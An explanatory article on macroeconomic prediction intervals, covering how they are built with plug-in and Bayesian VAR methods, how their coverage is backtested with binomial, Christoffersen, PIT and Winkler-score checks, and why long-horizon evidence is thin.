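# Prediction intervals for macroeconomic forecasts: how they are built, how their coverage is checked, and how they hold up over decades

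## What does a prediction interval promise, and why is the promise hard to keep for economic series?

A prediction interval is a range for a future value together with the probability that the value will fall inside it. For example, a forecast might put inflation at the end of next year between 1% and 5%, with 90% probability. A point forecast, such as "inflation will be 3%", doesn't show how far off it might be. Central banks use intervals to convey the uncertainty around their projections for the next two or three years. Pension funds, insurers and budget offices need them for spans of several decades.

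Forecasters can build an interval from a statistical model of the series, from computer simulations or from their past forecast errors. Whichever method they use, outcomes have tended to fall outside the interval more often than they should. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, reviewed the evidence of the time and concluded that intervals are too narrow on average. Many official forecasts come without any interval. Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, checked the main forecast reports of the seven central banks and found no explicit measure of uncertainty in those of Canada, France and Germany.

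### Stated and observed probability

An interval's nominal coverage is the probability the forecaster states. Checking that probability takes many forecasts, since even a correct 90% interval misses one time in ten. The empirical coverage is the number of past intervals that contained the outcome divided by the total number of intervals. Calibration means that the stated probabilities and observed frequencies agree, but they can differ widely. The statistician Rob Hyndman and his co-authors tested exponential smoothing, a popular family of methods that forecast from weighted averages of past values. The nominal 95% intervals covered between 71% and 87% of outcomes, as he recounts in R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014).

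A forecaster can reach 90% coverage with useless intervals by giving an extremely wide range nine times out of ten and an extremely narrow one the tenth time. So forecasters also want intervals that are as narrow as calibration allows.

Intervals with accurate average coverage can still be unreliable for particular series or periods. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) is a simulation study that compares TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model from Google, with classical methods on nine kinds of artificial series. Averaged over all nine, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered 80% to 83% of outcomes at every series length. In individual set-ups, coverage ranged from 58% to 92%, and no method in the comparison gave reliable 80% intervals on all nine. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) examines models whose coefficients drift over the years. Their 68%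 intervals had coverage close to 68%, but the misses for interest rates often came in clusters, so coverage during those periods was much lower.

### Densities and fan charts

A forecaster can give intervals at more than one level. A predictive density is a full probability distribution for the future value, and it determines the interval at every level. For example, the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the 50% interval runs from the 25th to the 75th. A fan chart draws several of these intervals as shaded bands at successive horizons, where the horizon (h) is how far ahead the forecast reaches. The bands usually widen as the horizon increases.

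The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November has fan charts for inflation, GDP growth and unemployment. The darkest band should contain the outcome on 30 occasions out of 100, and each of the two pairs of lighter bands adds another 30, so the whole fan should contain it on 90. Bank staff set the width from forecast errors since 2004 but left out pandemic errors as exceptional. The choice is defensible, but it means the 90 out of 100 applies to a future without a comparable upheaval.

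A fan chart is also a set of separate intervals, one per date, so it does not give the probability that the whole future path stays inside. If twelve monthly forecasts each have a correct 95% interval and the misses are independent, the probability of at least one miss during the year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Errors in neighbouring months tend to be correlated, which lowers this probability, but it stays well above 5%.

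### Confidence intervals and scenario ranges

People often confuse a prediction interval with a confidence interval for a parameter. Chatfield keeps the terms apart because a parameter is a fixed unknown number, while a future observation is still random at the time of the forecast. Suppose quarterly growth varies independently around a constant mean with a standard deviation of 1, and an economist has 319 quarters of data. The 90% confidence interval for the mean is the sample average ± 0.09, while the 90% prediction interval for next quarter's growth is the sample average ± 1.65. More data would shrink the confidence interval towards zero width, but the prediction interval's half-width would never fall below 1.64, because past data can't reveal next quarter's shock.

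Scenario ranges are a newer source of confusion. Next to its fan chart, the Bank of England's November report has a central projection of 4.0% inflation for the last quarter of 2027, an "adverse inflation" scenario of 5.5% and a "weaker demand" scenario of 3.6%. The range from 3.6% to 5.5% is not a prediction interval, because no probability is attached to it. Each scenario shows what would happen under particular assumptions about energy prices, wages and demand. In its April 2026 report the Bank published only scenarios, without a central forecast. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, objected that scenarios "cannot provide a baseline probability distribution". Even when a scenario has a percentile attached, the percentile may be for a different variable. Bank staff used option markets to place the most severe April scenario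 at roughly the 95th percentile of energy prices, which is not the 95th percentile of inflation.

Interest in scenarios comes partly from former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, whose review of the Bank of England's forecasting recommended dropping the fan chart and making more use of scenarios. Aikman and Barwell (2026) summarise the reactions. Unlike scenarios, a fan chart assigns probabilities, which can be right or wrong.

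### Where forecast errors come from

Hyndman lists four sources of uncertainty, and Chatfield's list of reasons for narrow intervals overlaps heavily with his:

- Future shocks. Things happen after the forecast date that nobody could have read from the data.
- Estimated parameters. The forecaster has to estimate the model's coefficients from a limited sample and gets them somewhat wrong.
- The wrong model. The equation itself may leave out something that matters, or the shocks may have fatter tails than the normal distribution allows.
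- Change. The economy may stop behaving as it did during the sample.

The standard textbook method deals with the first of these. It puts the estimated coefficients into the formula for the forecast-error variance as if they were the true ones, then reports the forecast plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. Hitchcock teaches this plug-in interval in *Forecasting and Time Series*. The interval leaves out parameter uncertainty, model error and later change. The omission of parameter uncertainty is long-standing. *A Justification of Conditional Confidence Intervals* (2017) points out that textbooks typically disregard estimation when they turn to prediction.

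Of these omissions, Chatfield thinks parameter uncertainty matters least. Its effect on coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, and he considers plug-in formulas usually adequate in this respect once n exceeds about 50. SFU's *STAT 804 Lecture 18 Notes* contain a similar judgment. In the growth example above, estimating the mean widened the interval by less than 0.2%. Treating parameter uncertainty as minor is reasonable for short horizons, but less so as the horizon lengthens.

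Model error appears to reduce coverage far more. Chatfield describes an exercise by the statistician David Draper, who examined ten econometric models for predicting the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. The models' forecasts often differed widely, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total predictive variance came from uncertainty about the future given the chosen model, which is normally the only part that analysts count. Searching for the best-fitting model adds to the problem, because the selected model fits its own sample better than it will fit new data. In another of Chatfield's examples, neural networks were fitted to airline passenger data, and the standard deviation of their errors was about twice as large on new data as on the data used for fitting. A normal 90% interval that is half as wide as it should be covers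 only about 59% of outcomes.

Shocks are hard to separate from lasting changes in the economy. UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) attributes about half of that miss to the energy price shock after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and most of the rest to other global shocks. But inflation then stayed high for longer than the Bank's models could explain, and Bank staff consider it possible that price and wage setting had changed in a lasting way. Something similar may be happening now. In July 2026 the Bank projected 2.1% inflation for the end of 2027, and by November, after a further rise in energy prices, it had raised that projection to 4.0%. November's adverse scenario was higher still, and even the lowest November scenario was 1.5 points above July's central projection.

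A sudden change in a series does not always make prediction intervals too narrow. *Foundation or Formula?* added a sudden break to the artificial series, and the classical methods' 80% intervals then covered 97% to nearly 100% of outcomes. The break had inflated the estimated variance, which made the intervals far too wide.

### Persistence and the width of the interval

Even with the right model and known parameters, the width of an interval depends heavily on persistence, meaning how slowly the effect of a shock fades. The simplest model that captures it is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

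y(t) = φ·y(t−1) + ε(t)

Here y is the series measured as a deviation from its mean, ε is a fresh shock each period with standard deviation s, and φ is the share of last period's deviation that carries over. The best forecast h periods ahead is φʰ times today's value. The forecast error is the sum of the shocks still to come, each shrunk by the time it has had to fade: the latest shock counts in full, the one before it by φ, the one before that by φ², and so on. Since the shocks are independent, their variances add up:

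s²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^(2(h−1))) = s²(1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²)

When φ = 1 the series is a random walk. Nothing shrinks, and the variance is simply h·s². For normal shocks with s = 1, the 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.645 times the square root of the variance, which gives these half-widths:

| φ | 1 step ahead | 4 steps | 40 steps | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.64 | 2.50 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
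| 0.97 | 1.64 | 3.15 | 6.46 | 6.77 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 3.29 | 10.4 | none |

One step ahead, persistence makes no difference to the interval's width. Forty steps ahead, which is ten years of quarterly data, the random walk's interval is almost four times as wide as the one for φ = 0.8. Chatfield warns against a rule of thumb that multiplies the one-step variance by h for any series. In the table, the rule is correct only for the random walk, in the bottom row.

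Estimation error starts to cause problems in the middle row. With 319 observations, the standard error of an estimate of φ near 0.97 is about 0.014, so 1 is only about two standard errors away. The usual test rejects φ = 1 only when the estimate is nearly three standard errors below it, because estimates run low when the true value is close to 1. Data from an economy with φ = 0.97 will therefore often fail to rule out a random walk. This hardly matters at four steps, where the two intervals are close (3.15 against 3.29), but at forty steps the random-walk interval is 60% wider. A plug-in interval uses a single value of φ and ignores the uncertainty about it.

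*Probability Assessments of an Ice-Free Arctic* (2019) shows the same problem in a model of sea ice with a trend and AR(1) deviations. An interval that ignores parameter error stops widening about twelve months ahead, while one that includes it keeps widening as the trend is extended. Chatfield's 1/n argument and the worry about parameters are therefore compatible, because they apply at different horizons.

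### I(0), I(1) and the cases in between

Shocks fade quickly in an I(0) series, such as an AR(1) with φ = 0.8, and never fade in an I(1) series, such as a random walk. The number in parentheses is how many times one must difference the series, replacing each value with its change from the previous one, to make it I(0). It can also be a fraction d between 0 and 1, in which case shocks fade slowly. After forty quarters, a series with d = 0.4 retains about 5% of a shock, while an AR(1) with φ = 0.8 retains about 0.01%.

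GDP growth is close to I(0), since a bad quarter is a poor guide to growth three years later. The level of GDP is then close to I(1), because lost output stays lost unless unusually fast growth makes it up. *Estimates of Uncertainty around the RBA's Forecasts* (2012), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, likewise explains that surprises persist in levels but not in growth rates, so forecast errors for the level of GDP and for unemployment clearly grow with the horizon. Interest rates are also close to I(1). Short-term US rates climbed, with interruptions, from the 1940s to 1981 and then fell for most of four decades. Inflation looked close to I(1) in the 1970s and much closer to I(0) in the calm years before 2020. A fractional d is one way to model a series like this, which neither label fits.

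There are few data to decide such questions. US quarterly GDP figures start in 1947, so there are 319 observations through the third quarter of 2026, and no country's postwar quarterly record reaches 350. Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019), in *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series*, put the small sample first among the obstacles to long forecasts, ahead of persistence, changing variance and structural change. Three hundred quarters are plenty for learning about shocks that fade within a year, but they contain only one long rise and one long fall in interest rates. The uncertainty of an average over the next few decades depends mostly on such slow swings.

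## How is stated coverage checked against what happened?

Nobody can check an interval for the next 25 years until those years are over, so economists test the method on past data. They pick an earlier date, compute an interval from the data before it and see whether the interval contained the outcome. They repeat this for many dates and count how often it did. This is called a pseudo-out-of-sample test, "pseudo" because the person running it already knows the history.

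### How the backtest works

Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six forecasting models on about 150 years of annual data from up to 18 countries. Their target is the long-run average, the mean of a series over the next h years, with h equal to 10, 25 or 50. For growth in GDP per person, where the data run from 1871 to 2020, the ten-year test has these steps:

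1. Estimate the model on the first 48 years, 1871 to 1918.
2. Compute a 68% interval for average growth over 1919–1928.
3. Record a hit if actual average growth fell inside the interval and a miss if it did not.
4. Move forward one year, re-estimate the model and compute an interval for 1920–1929.
5. Continue until the last window, 2011–2020, and compute the empirical coverage.

With T years of data, an initial sample of R years and a horizon of h years, the test yields T + 1 − R − h forecasts. Here that gives 93 forecasts at a ten-year horizon, 78 at 25 years and 53 at 50 years.

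In step 4 the economist decides whether to keep the oldest data. A rolling sample keeps its length fixed, so the forecast for 2011–2020 uses only data from 1963 to 2010. An expanding sample keeps everything back to 1871. Rolling samples adapt sooner if the economy has changed, but they discard useful data if it hasn't. Lunsford and West ran every test both ways. Estimating the model only once takes less computation. Oancea (2026), in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, fitted a forecasting model to the earliest block of each of 48 economic and financial series, kept it fixed, and updated only the intervals around its forecasts as new errors came in.

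Knowledge from after the forecast date can leak into a backtest, including through the choice of model, and make the method look better than it is. Three of Lunsford and West's six models come from a method published in 2016, so nobody could have used them in 1918. A researcher who tries twenty models and reports the one with the best historical coverage is also using the outcomes to choose it.

Data revisions also complicate the check. Statistical offices publish a first estimate of GDP within weeks or months and then revise it for years. In a strict test, the model uses only the figures that were available on each forecast date, which requires an archive of every past release (a "vintage"). The tester must also decide whether to compare the interval with the first published figure or the revised one. An interval can contain one and miss the other, so the choice should match what the forecaster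 was trying to predict. Interest rates don't have this problem because they aren't revised. Lunsford and West used only the latest vintage and set revisions aside. They had little choice for the early decades, since no office was publishing GDP in 1918 and historians reconstructed those figures much later.

### The binomial test of coverage

Suppose a forecaster has issued 90% intervals one quarter ahead for ten years, 40 intervals in all. If the 90% is right and the misses are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

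P(k misses) = C(40, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁴⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 40 intervals miss. The expected number of misses is four. The probability of eight or more is 4.2%, so an economist testing for too many misses at the usual 5% level would reject the stated coverage after eight misses but not seven.

Passing this test is weak evidence that an interval's coverage is correct. A 90% interval that actually covers only 80% of outcomes has a 56% chance of producing the eight or more misses in 40 forecasts needed to fail, so it would pass almost half the time.

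A large-sample version of the test uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the record is at the observed miss rate and at the stated one. With x misses in n forecasts and a stated miss rate of α, the statistic is

2 × [x·ln((x/n)/α) + (n − x)·ln((1 − x/n)/(1 − α))]

If the stated coverage is right, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Eight misses in 40 forecasts give 3.55, just short of rejection, partly because this version of the test also rejects when there are too few misses. The verdict on a ten-year record can therefore depend on which version is used.

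### Right 90% of the time, but wrong in clusters

The binomial test uses the number of misses but not their order. For example, two records of 100 quarterly forecasts with 90% intervals could each have ten misses, the expected number. In one record, the misses are scattered, with no two in a row. In the other, they come in two runs of five, perhaps during an oil shock and a banking crisis. Coverage is 90% in both, but in the second record the intervals cover the outcome 98% of the time after a hit (87 of 89) and 20% of the time after a miss (2 of 10). Anyone who had just seen a miss in that record would have had good reason to doubt that the next interval had a 90% chance of covering the outcome.

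Christoffersen (1998) developed the standard tests of stated coverage in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*. He objected that most earlier work tested only average coverage and assumed that errors had constant variance, even where the data clearly contradicted this. As Diebold (2018) recalls in *Peter Christoffersen and Forecast Evaluation*, the key insight was that hits, the outcomes that fall inside their intervals, must occur at the stated rate and be independent over time.

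The independence test compares two descriptions of the record. One gives every interval the same probability of a miss. The other allows one probability after a hit and a different one after a miss. In the clustered record there are 99 pairs of neighbouring forecasts, and the log-likelihoods are:

- same probability: 89·ln(89/99) + 10·ln(10/99) = −32.40
- separate probabilities: 87·ln(87/89) + 2·ln(2/89) + 8·ln(8/10) + 2·ln(2/10) = −14.57

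Twice the difference is 35.7, far above the 3.84 needed to reject independence. For the scattered record the statistic is 2.3, too low to reject independence. Christoffersen's test of conditional coverage adds the coverage statistic to the independence statistic and compares the sum with 5.99. The clustered record passes the coverage test, with a statistic of essentially zero, but fails the combined test because of the clusters.

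Clusters of misses usually mean that the interval's width has not kept up with the volatility of the series. Banks have the same problem with Value-at-Risk, a loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, sorts tests of Value-at-Risk models by whether they examine average coverage, independence of misses, or both.

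The independence test compares only neighbouring forecasts, so an interval that misses every fourth quarter because of a badly handled seasonal pattern can pass. The test also needs a fair number of misses. Forty forecasts with 90% intervals should produce about four, so there are only about four cases for estimating what happens after a miss. For such short records, Wallis (2001) recast the tests as chi-squared tests on tables of counts and worked out their exact small-sample distributions. He applied them to two sets of inflation forecasts, one from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters.

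### Checking the whole distribution

A test of a forecaster's 90% intervals doesn't check their 50% intervals. If the forecaster supplies a full predictive density, the probability integral transform (PIT) can be used to check every level at once. The PIT is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. For example, if the forecast for growth was normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and growth came in at 3.3, the PIT is 0.90. The outcome lies in the central 90% interval when the PIT is between 0.05 and 0.95, and in the central 50% interval when it is between 0.25 and 0.75.

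If the densities are correct, PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, proved that the PITs of correct one-step forecasts are also independent of each other. The paper recommends plotting the PITs in a histogram, because its shape indicates what is wrong with the densities. Too many PITs near 0 and 1 mean the densities are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a pile-up at one end means the forecasts are biased.

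A flat histogram isn't enough because, as with 90% coverage, a forecast can be right on average but wrong in particular periods. Diebold and his co-authors simulated 8,000 observations of a series with fat tails and shifting volatility, estimated models on the first half and forecast the second. When they used the series' long-run distribution as the forecast for every period, the histogram was almost perfectly flat. But the squared deviations of the PITs from their mean were strongly correlated over time, because the forecast didn't account for changes in volatility. Only a model with the right volatility and the right tails passed both checks.

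When forecasts look more than one step ahead, though, correlated errors are no longer a sign of failure. Suppose a perfect forecaster predicts two quarters ahead. The error in the spring forecast for autumn comes from the summer and autumn shocks, and the error in the summer forecast for winter comes from the autumn and winter shocks. Both errors contain the autumn shock, which neither forecast could have foreseen. In the AR(1) model of the previous section with φ = 0.8, the correlation between the two errors is 0.8/(1 + 0.8²), or 0.49. At horizon h, errors can be correlated up to h − 1 periods apart and should be independent beyond that. Christoffersen's independence test, applied without adjustment to forecasts eight quarters ahead, would therefore often reject a perfect forecaster.

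For forecasts made h periods ahead, Diebold and his co-authors suggest splitting the record into h groups, each containing every h-th forecast, so that no two forecasts in a group share a shock. They suggest testing each group at a level of 5%/h and rejecting the forecasts if any group fails. They had daily stock returns in mind, with more than 4,000 days to test on, and expected the splitting to weaken the test only slightly. It weakens the test much more in macroeconomics, where records are shorter. Forty forecasts made eight quarters ahead, for example, form eight groups of five. At a level of 5%/8, or about 0.6%, a group of five 90% intervals fails the coverage test only if at least four of them miss.

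### One score for width and misses

Hit rates and PITs check calibration but give no credit for narrow intervals. The usual measure that rewards both is the Winkler score. For an interval from L to U with nominal coverage 1 − α and an outcome y, it is

- U − L if y is inside the interval,
- U − L + (2/α)(L − y) if y is below it,
- U − L + (2/α)(y − U) if y is above it.

The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, so a lower score is better. At the 68% level α is 0.32, and the penalty is 2/0.32 = 6.25 for each unit by which the interval misses. The penalty per unit is 20 for a 90% interval and 40 for a 95% interval. If the outcome is 5, the 68% interval [0, 4] misses by one unit and scores 4 + 6.25 = 10.25, while [−1, 5] contains the outcome and scores 6. If the outcome were 3, both intervals would contain it and the narrower one would score better,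 4 against 6. A single comparison therefore proves little, so economists average the score over the whole backtest.

The factor 2/α gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the interval they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper end of a 68% interval by a small amount. The width penalty rises by that amount, but the penalty for a miss falls by 6.25 (2/0.32) times that amount whenever the outcome lies above the interval. The two effects balance when the probability of an outcome above the interval is 1/6.25 = 16%, which is the probability that a central 68% interval should leave there. The same holds at the lower end.

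If prediction intervals are judged separately on coverage and average width, a forecaster can score better by making some of them useless. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. (Conformal prediction is a family of methods that set the width of an interval from a model's past errors.) In the example, 60% of patients recover from an illness within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient [0, 4] years. Bob tells three-quarters of his patients, chosen at random, [0, 5], and the rest [0, 0], which means immediate recovery. Bob's coverage is 0.75 × 80% = 60%, the same as Alice's, and his average width is 3.75 years compared with her 4, but his intervals are useless to a quarter of his patients.

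The trick works when coverage rises proportionally more than width. For example, going from 60% to 80% raises coverage by a third but width by only a quarter. Min and colleagues prove that the trick fails when errors are normal. They also tested it on ten real data sets, adding a bias to the outcomes so that the models were wrong. It shortened the average interval in nine of the ten, by about 5% at most, with coverage practically unchanged. As a check, they propose "interval stability", the variance of an interval's width across repeated runs on the same case. This variance is zero for any method without a random element, so the check detects Bob's trick but misses a deterministic method that is too narrow in some years and too wide in others.

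Oancea reports this criticism and points out that the trick does not work on the Winkler score, which adds a penalty proportional to how far an outcome lies outside the interval. The patient example confirms this. At 60% nominal coverage, each year of miss adds 5 to the score. Let A be the average number of years by which recovery runs past year four, counting zero for patients who recover sooner. Alice's average score is 4 + 5A. At most 40% of patients are still ill during the fifth year, so Bob's [0, 5] scores at least 5 + 5(A − 0.4) on average. At least 40% are ill throughout the first four years, so his [0, 0] scores at least 5(A + 1.6). Weighting these by 0.75 and 0.25 gives at least 4.25 + 5A, so Bob's average score is worse than Alice's by at least 0.25, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

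A method with good average scores can still cover fewer outcomes than its stated rate. In Oancea's comparison of seven methods on 48 series, one method had the lowest (best) Winkler score on 32 series, but its nominal 90% intervals covered less than 85% of outcomes on 20 series and only 75% on the worst. Oancea's own method had wider intervals and poorer scores, but its coverage never fell below 80%. A forecaster who must defend a published 90% figure could reasonably prefer the wider intervals.

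The score is also designed for intervals that leave equal probability on each side. In *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) give an example with a strongly skewed distribution, where the shortest 75% interval has a width of 0.13 and an average score of 0.29. A longer interval, with a width of 0.19 and only 70% coverage, gets a better score of 0.26 because its ends lie closer to the 12.5th and 87.5th percentiles. They conclude that economists would do better to compare full densities, for which sound scoring rules exist. Even then, no ranking suits every user. The choice between a density with the right centre but too much spread and one with the right spread but the wrong centre depends on what the user needs the forecast for.

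### How little overlapping windows can prove

Shocks shared by overlapping forecasts complicate the test at two quarters and dominate it at long horizons. Lunsford and West's 93 ten-year forecasts of GDP growth provide far less evidence than 93 independent forecasts would, because neighboring windows such as 1919–1928 and 1920–1929 have nine years in common. The slump of 1932 falls in ten of the windows and the pandemic year 2020 in only one. Without overlap, the 102 years from 1919 to 2020 contain only ten windows of ten years, four of 25 years or two of 50.

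The standard error of an observed coverage rate is √(c(1 − c)/n), where c is the true coverage and n the number of independent forecasts. For 68% intervals it comes to:

| Horizon | Forecasts in the test | Standard error if all were independent | Windows without overlap | Standard error with those windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 93 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 25 years | 78 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.23 |
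| 50 years | 53 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.33 |

Overlapping windows hold a little more information than separate ones, but the last column is the better guide. At 25 years, an observed coverage of 45% is only one standard error below 68%. An interval with true coverage of 68% would contain the outcome in two or fewer of four separate windows 38% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 5 percentage points would take 87 separate 25-year windows, or almost 2,200 years of data.

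Because these samples are so small, Lunsford and West tested 68% intervals rather than 90% or 95% intervals. With ten windows, the standard error for a 90% interval is 0.095, which is smaller than for a 68% interval but almost as large as the 10% miss rate being tested. Over four windows, an interval with 90% coverage has no misses 66% of the time, and one with 80% coverage has none 41% of the time, so a record without misses barely distinguishes them. At the 68% level, misses are common enough that counting them gives some evidence of whether an interval is far too wide as well as whether it is too narrow. Testing at this level provides little evidence about the tails, however, and a pension fund may care most about outcomes that occur one time in twenty.

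Adding countries makes the estimate of coverage more precise, but by less than their number suggests. Lunsford and West's full test covers 136 series, which makes 272 coverage rates with both kinds of sample, and they report the median and spread of these rates. But countries go through the same wars, oil shocks and swings in interest rates. Oancea makes the same point about a panel of 28 European inflation series, which all went through the surge of 2021–23. With 17 countries and four separate windows each, the standard error of average coverage would fall from 0.23 for one country to 0.06 if hits in different countries were independent, but only to 0.14 if they had a correlation of 0.3.

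## How are Bayesian intervals built, and in what sense are they right 90% of the time?

Bayesian forecasters start with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses their beliefs about a model's unknown parameters before they see the data. They update it with Bayes' rule to get the posterior. A plug-in interval uses one value for each parameter, but a Bayesian interval averages over all possible values, weighted by their posterior probability, so it includes parameter uncertainty without a separate correction.

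### An unknown average

Suppose annual growth varies independently around a constant mean μ, with a known standard deviation s. An economist has T years of data and a flat prior, which treats every value of μ as equally likely. The posterior for μ is then normal, centred on the sample average, with variance s²/T. Next year's growth is μ plus a new shock with variance s². The shock is independent of everything in the data, so the two variances add up:

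s² + s²/T = s²(1 + 1/T)

The plug-in interval includes only the s² term. With 319 observations the difference is tiny, as in the earlier growth example, but with 20 years of data the Bayesian 90% interval is 2.5% wider than the plug-in interval. If the economist also has to estimate s, a t distribution replaces the normal one, and the Bayesian interval is about 8% wider.

An informative prior also moves the interval's centre. Suppose s is 2 percentage points and growth averaged 2% over the 20 years. The economist's prior for μ is normal with mean 3% and standard deviation 0.5. The average of 16 years of data would have the same standard deviation, 2/√16 = 0.5, so the prior counts as much as 16 years of data. The posterior mean is (20 × 2 + 16 × 3)/36 = 2.44%, and the predictive variance is s²(1 + 1/36). The 90% interval for next year's growth runs from −0.9% to 5.8%.

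### Vector autoregressions and the Minnesota prior

Most Bayesian forecasting of the economy uses vector autoregressions (VARs), which extend the AR(1) model to several series at once. Each variable depends on its own past values and on those of all the others:

y(t) = c + B₁·y(t−1) + … + Bₚ·y(t−p) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is a list of n variables, c is a list of constants, each B is an n-by-n table of coefficients, p is the number of lags, and ε(t) is a list of shocks that may be correlated with each other.

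A vector autoregression with n variables and p lags has n(1 + np) coefficients, so four variables with four lags need 68. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) uses 16 monthly variables and 12 lags, which gives each equation 193 coefficients to estimate from about 730 months of data. With that many coefficients, ordinary least squares would fit a lot of noise.

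The usual remedy is the Minnesota prior, which Robert Litterman introduced around 1980. It starts from the belief that each variable mostly follows its own recent past. Clark (2009), in *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, gives a typical version for quarterly US data. The prior mean of a variable's coefficient on its own last value is 0.25 for GDP growth and 0.8 for unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate (the Federal Reserve's policy rate), and the prior mean of every other coefficient is zero. The prior standard deviation is 0.2 for a variable's own first lag and half that for the first lag of another variable (after an adjustment for units), and it shrinks in proportion to 1/lag. In the growth equation, the coefficient on unemployment four quarters earlier therefore has a prior standard deviation of 0.025.

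The prior pulls each estimate towards its prior mean, most strongly where the data contain little information. Economists call this shrinkage. It adds some bias but makes the estimates much less noisy. The forecaster can also use the data to set how strongly to shrink.

### Simulating the future

For the unknown average, a formula gives the predictive density. A VAR several steps ahead has no such formula, because the forecast multiplies uncertain coefficients by each other. Bayesian forecasters simulate instead:

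1. Draw one set of coefficients and shock variances from the posterior.
2. Draw random shocks for every future period, using those variances.
3. Feed the shocks through the VAR equation one period at a time, with each simulated value serving as a lag for the next. This gives one possible future path.
4. Repeat thousands of times.
5. At each horizon, sort the simulated values. The 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval.

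Skipping step 1 and reusing the same parameter estimates every time would produce a plug-in interval. According to *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* (2026), averaging over the parameters distinguishes Bayesian from frequentist forecasting, although the bootstrap achieves something similar by resampling the data.

The AR(1) example shows the effect of step 1. At forty quarters, the 90% half-width was 6.5 for φ = 0.97 and 10.4 for φ = 1, and it is often impossible to tell from the data which value is correct. If the posterior gives each value a probability of one half and the series is currently at its mean, half of the simulated paths come from each model, and the interval that contains 90% of all paths has a half-width of about 8.6.

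Step 1 is the hardest to compute, because the posterior of a realistic model has no formula either. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods instead draw each block of parameters in turn, given the latest draws of the others. The early draws depend on the starting point, so Clark discarded the first 10,000 and then kept every fifth draw from another 50,000. The number of draws limits the precision of the interval. With 1,000 independent draws, only 50 lie below the simulated 5th percentile, which could easily be the true 4th or 6th.

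The simulated paths contain more information than a fan chart. To estimate the probability of a recession, a forecaster can count the share of paths with two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. Akram, Binning and Maih (2016), in *Joint Prediction Bands for Macroeconomic Risk Management*, used 200,000 simulated paths of US growth, inflation and interest rates to draw bands for whole paths. They measured each path's largest deviation from the average path, in standard deviations, and drew the 68% band around the 68% of paths with the smallest such deviations. These bands were much wider than the usual date-by-date intervals. The distribution of their simulated interest rates had two peaks, one near zero and one at the level a normal policy rule would set. A central interval hides this pattern because it includes the unlikely values between the peaks.

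### When volatility changes

The simulated intervals depend on what the model assumes about the shocks, and the basic VAR assumes that the variance of the shocks never changes. The volatility of US growth and inflation fell sharply in the mid-1980s, a change that economists call the Great Moderation. A constant-variance model fitted to data from 1960 onwards averages the turbulent 1970s with the calm years that followed. Clark expected such a model to give intervals for 2007 that were far too wide, and a model fitted only to 1985–2008 to give intervals for 2009 that were too narrow.

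Models with stochastic volatility let the variance drift. In Clark's version, the logarithm of each shock's variance follows a random walk:

log λ(t) = log λ(t−1) + ν(t)

Here λ is the variance and ν is a small random change. In the simulation, the variance also drifts over the forecast period, so the interval reflects uncertainty about future volatility. If ν has a variance of 0.035 per quarter, a value Clark used in setting his prior, a one-standard-deviation rise over two years would make the shocks about 30% larger.

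Clark tested this on forecasts made from 1985 to 2008, using the data available at the time and treating the second published estimates of growth and inflation as the outcomes. That gives 95 one-quarter-ahead forecasts for each variable. The table shows the percentage of outcomes inside nominal 70% intervals. All the models include a prior on long-run averages.

| | 1 quarter, constant variance, data since 1961 | 1 quarter, constant variance, last 20 years | 1 quarter, stochastic volatility, last 20 years | 2 years, stochastic volatility, last 20 years |
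|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 88.4 | 85.3 | 70.5 | 72.7 |
| Unemployment | 86.3 | 84.2 | 72.6 | 70.5 |
| Inflation | 84.2 | 73.7 | 71.6 | 79.5 |
| Federal funds rate | 94.7 | 90.5 | 78.9 | 62.5 |

If misses were independent, the standard error of a 70% coverage rate over 95 forecasts would be 4.7 points. The constant-variance intervals based on all the data were therefore clearly too wide for every variable. Dropping the oldest data improved coverage a little, and stochastic volatility brought three of the four variables within 3 points of 70%. Clark got similar results one quarter ahead from one-variable models, whose coverage fell from 86–95% to 65–73% when he added stochastic volatility. How a model treated variance therefore affected coverage more than whether it had several variables.

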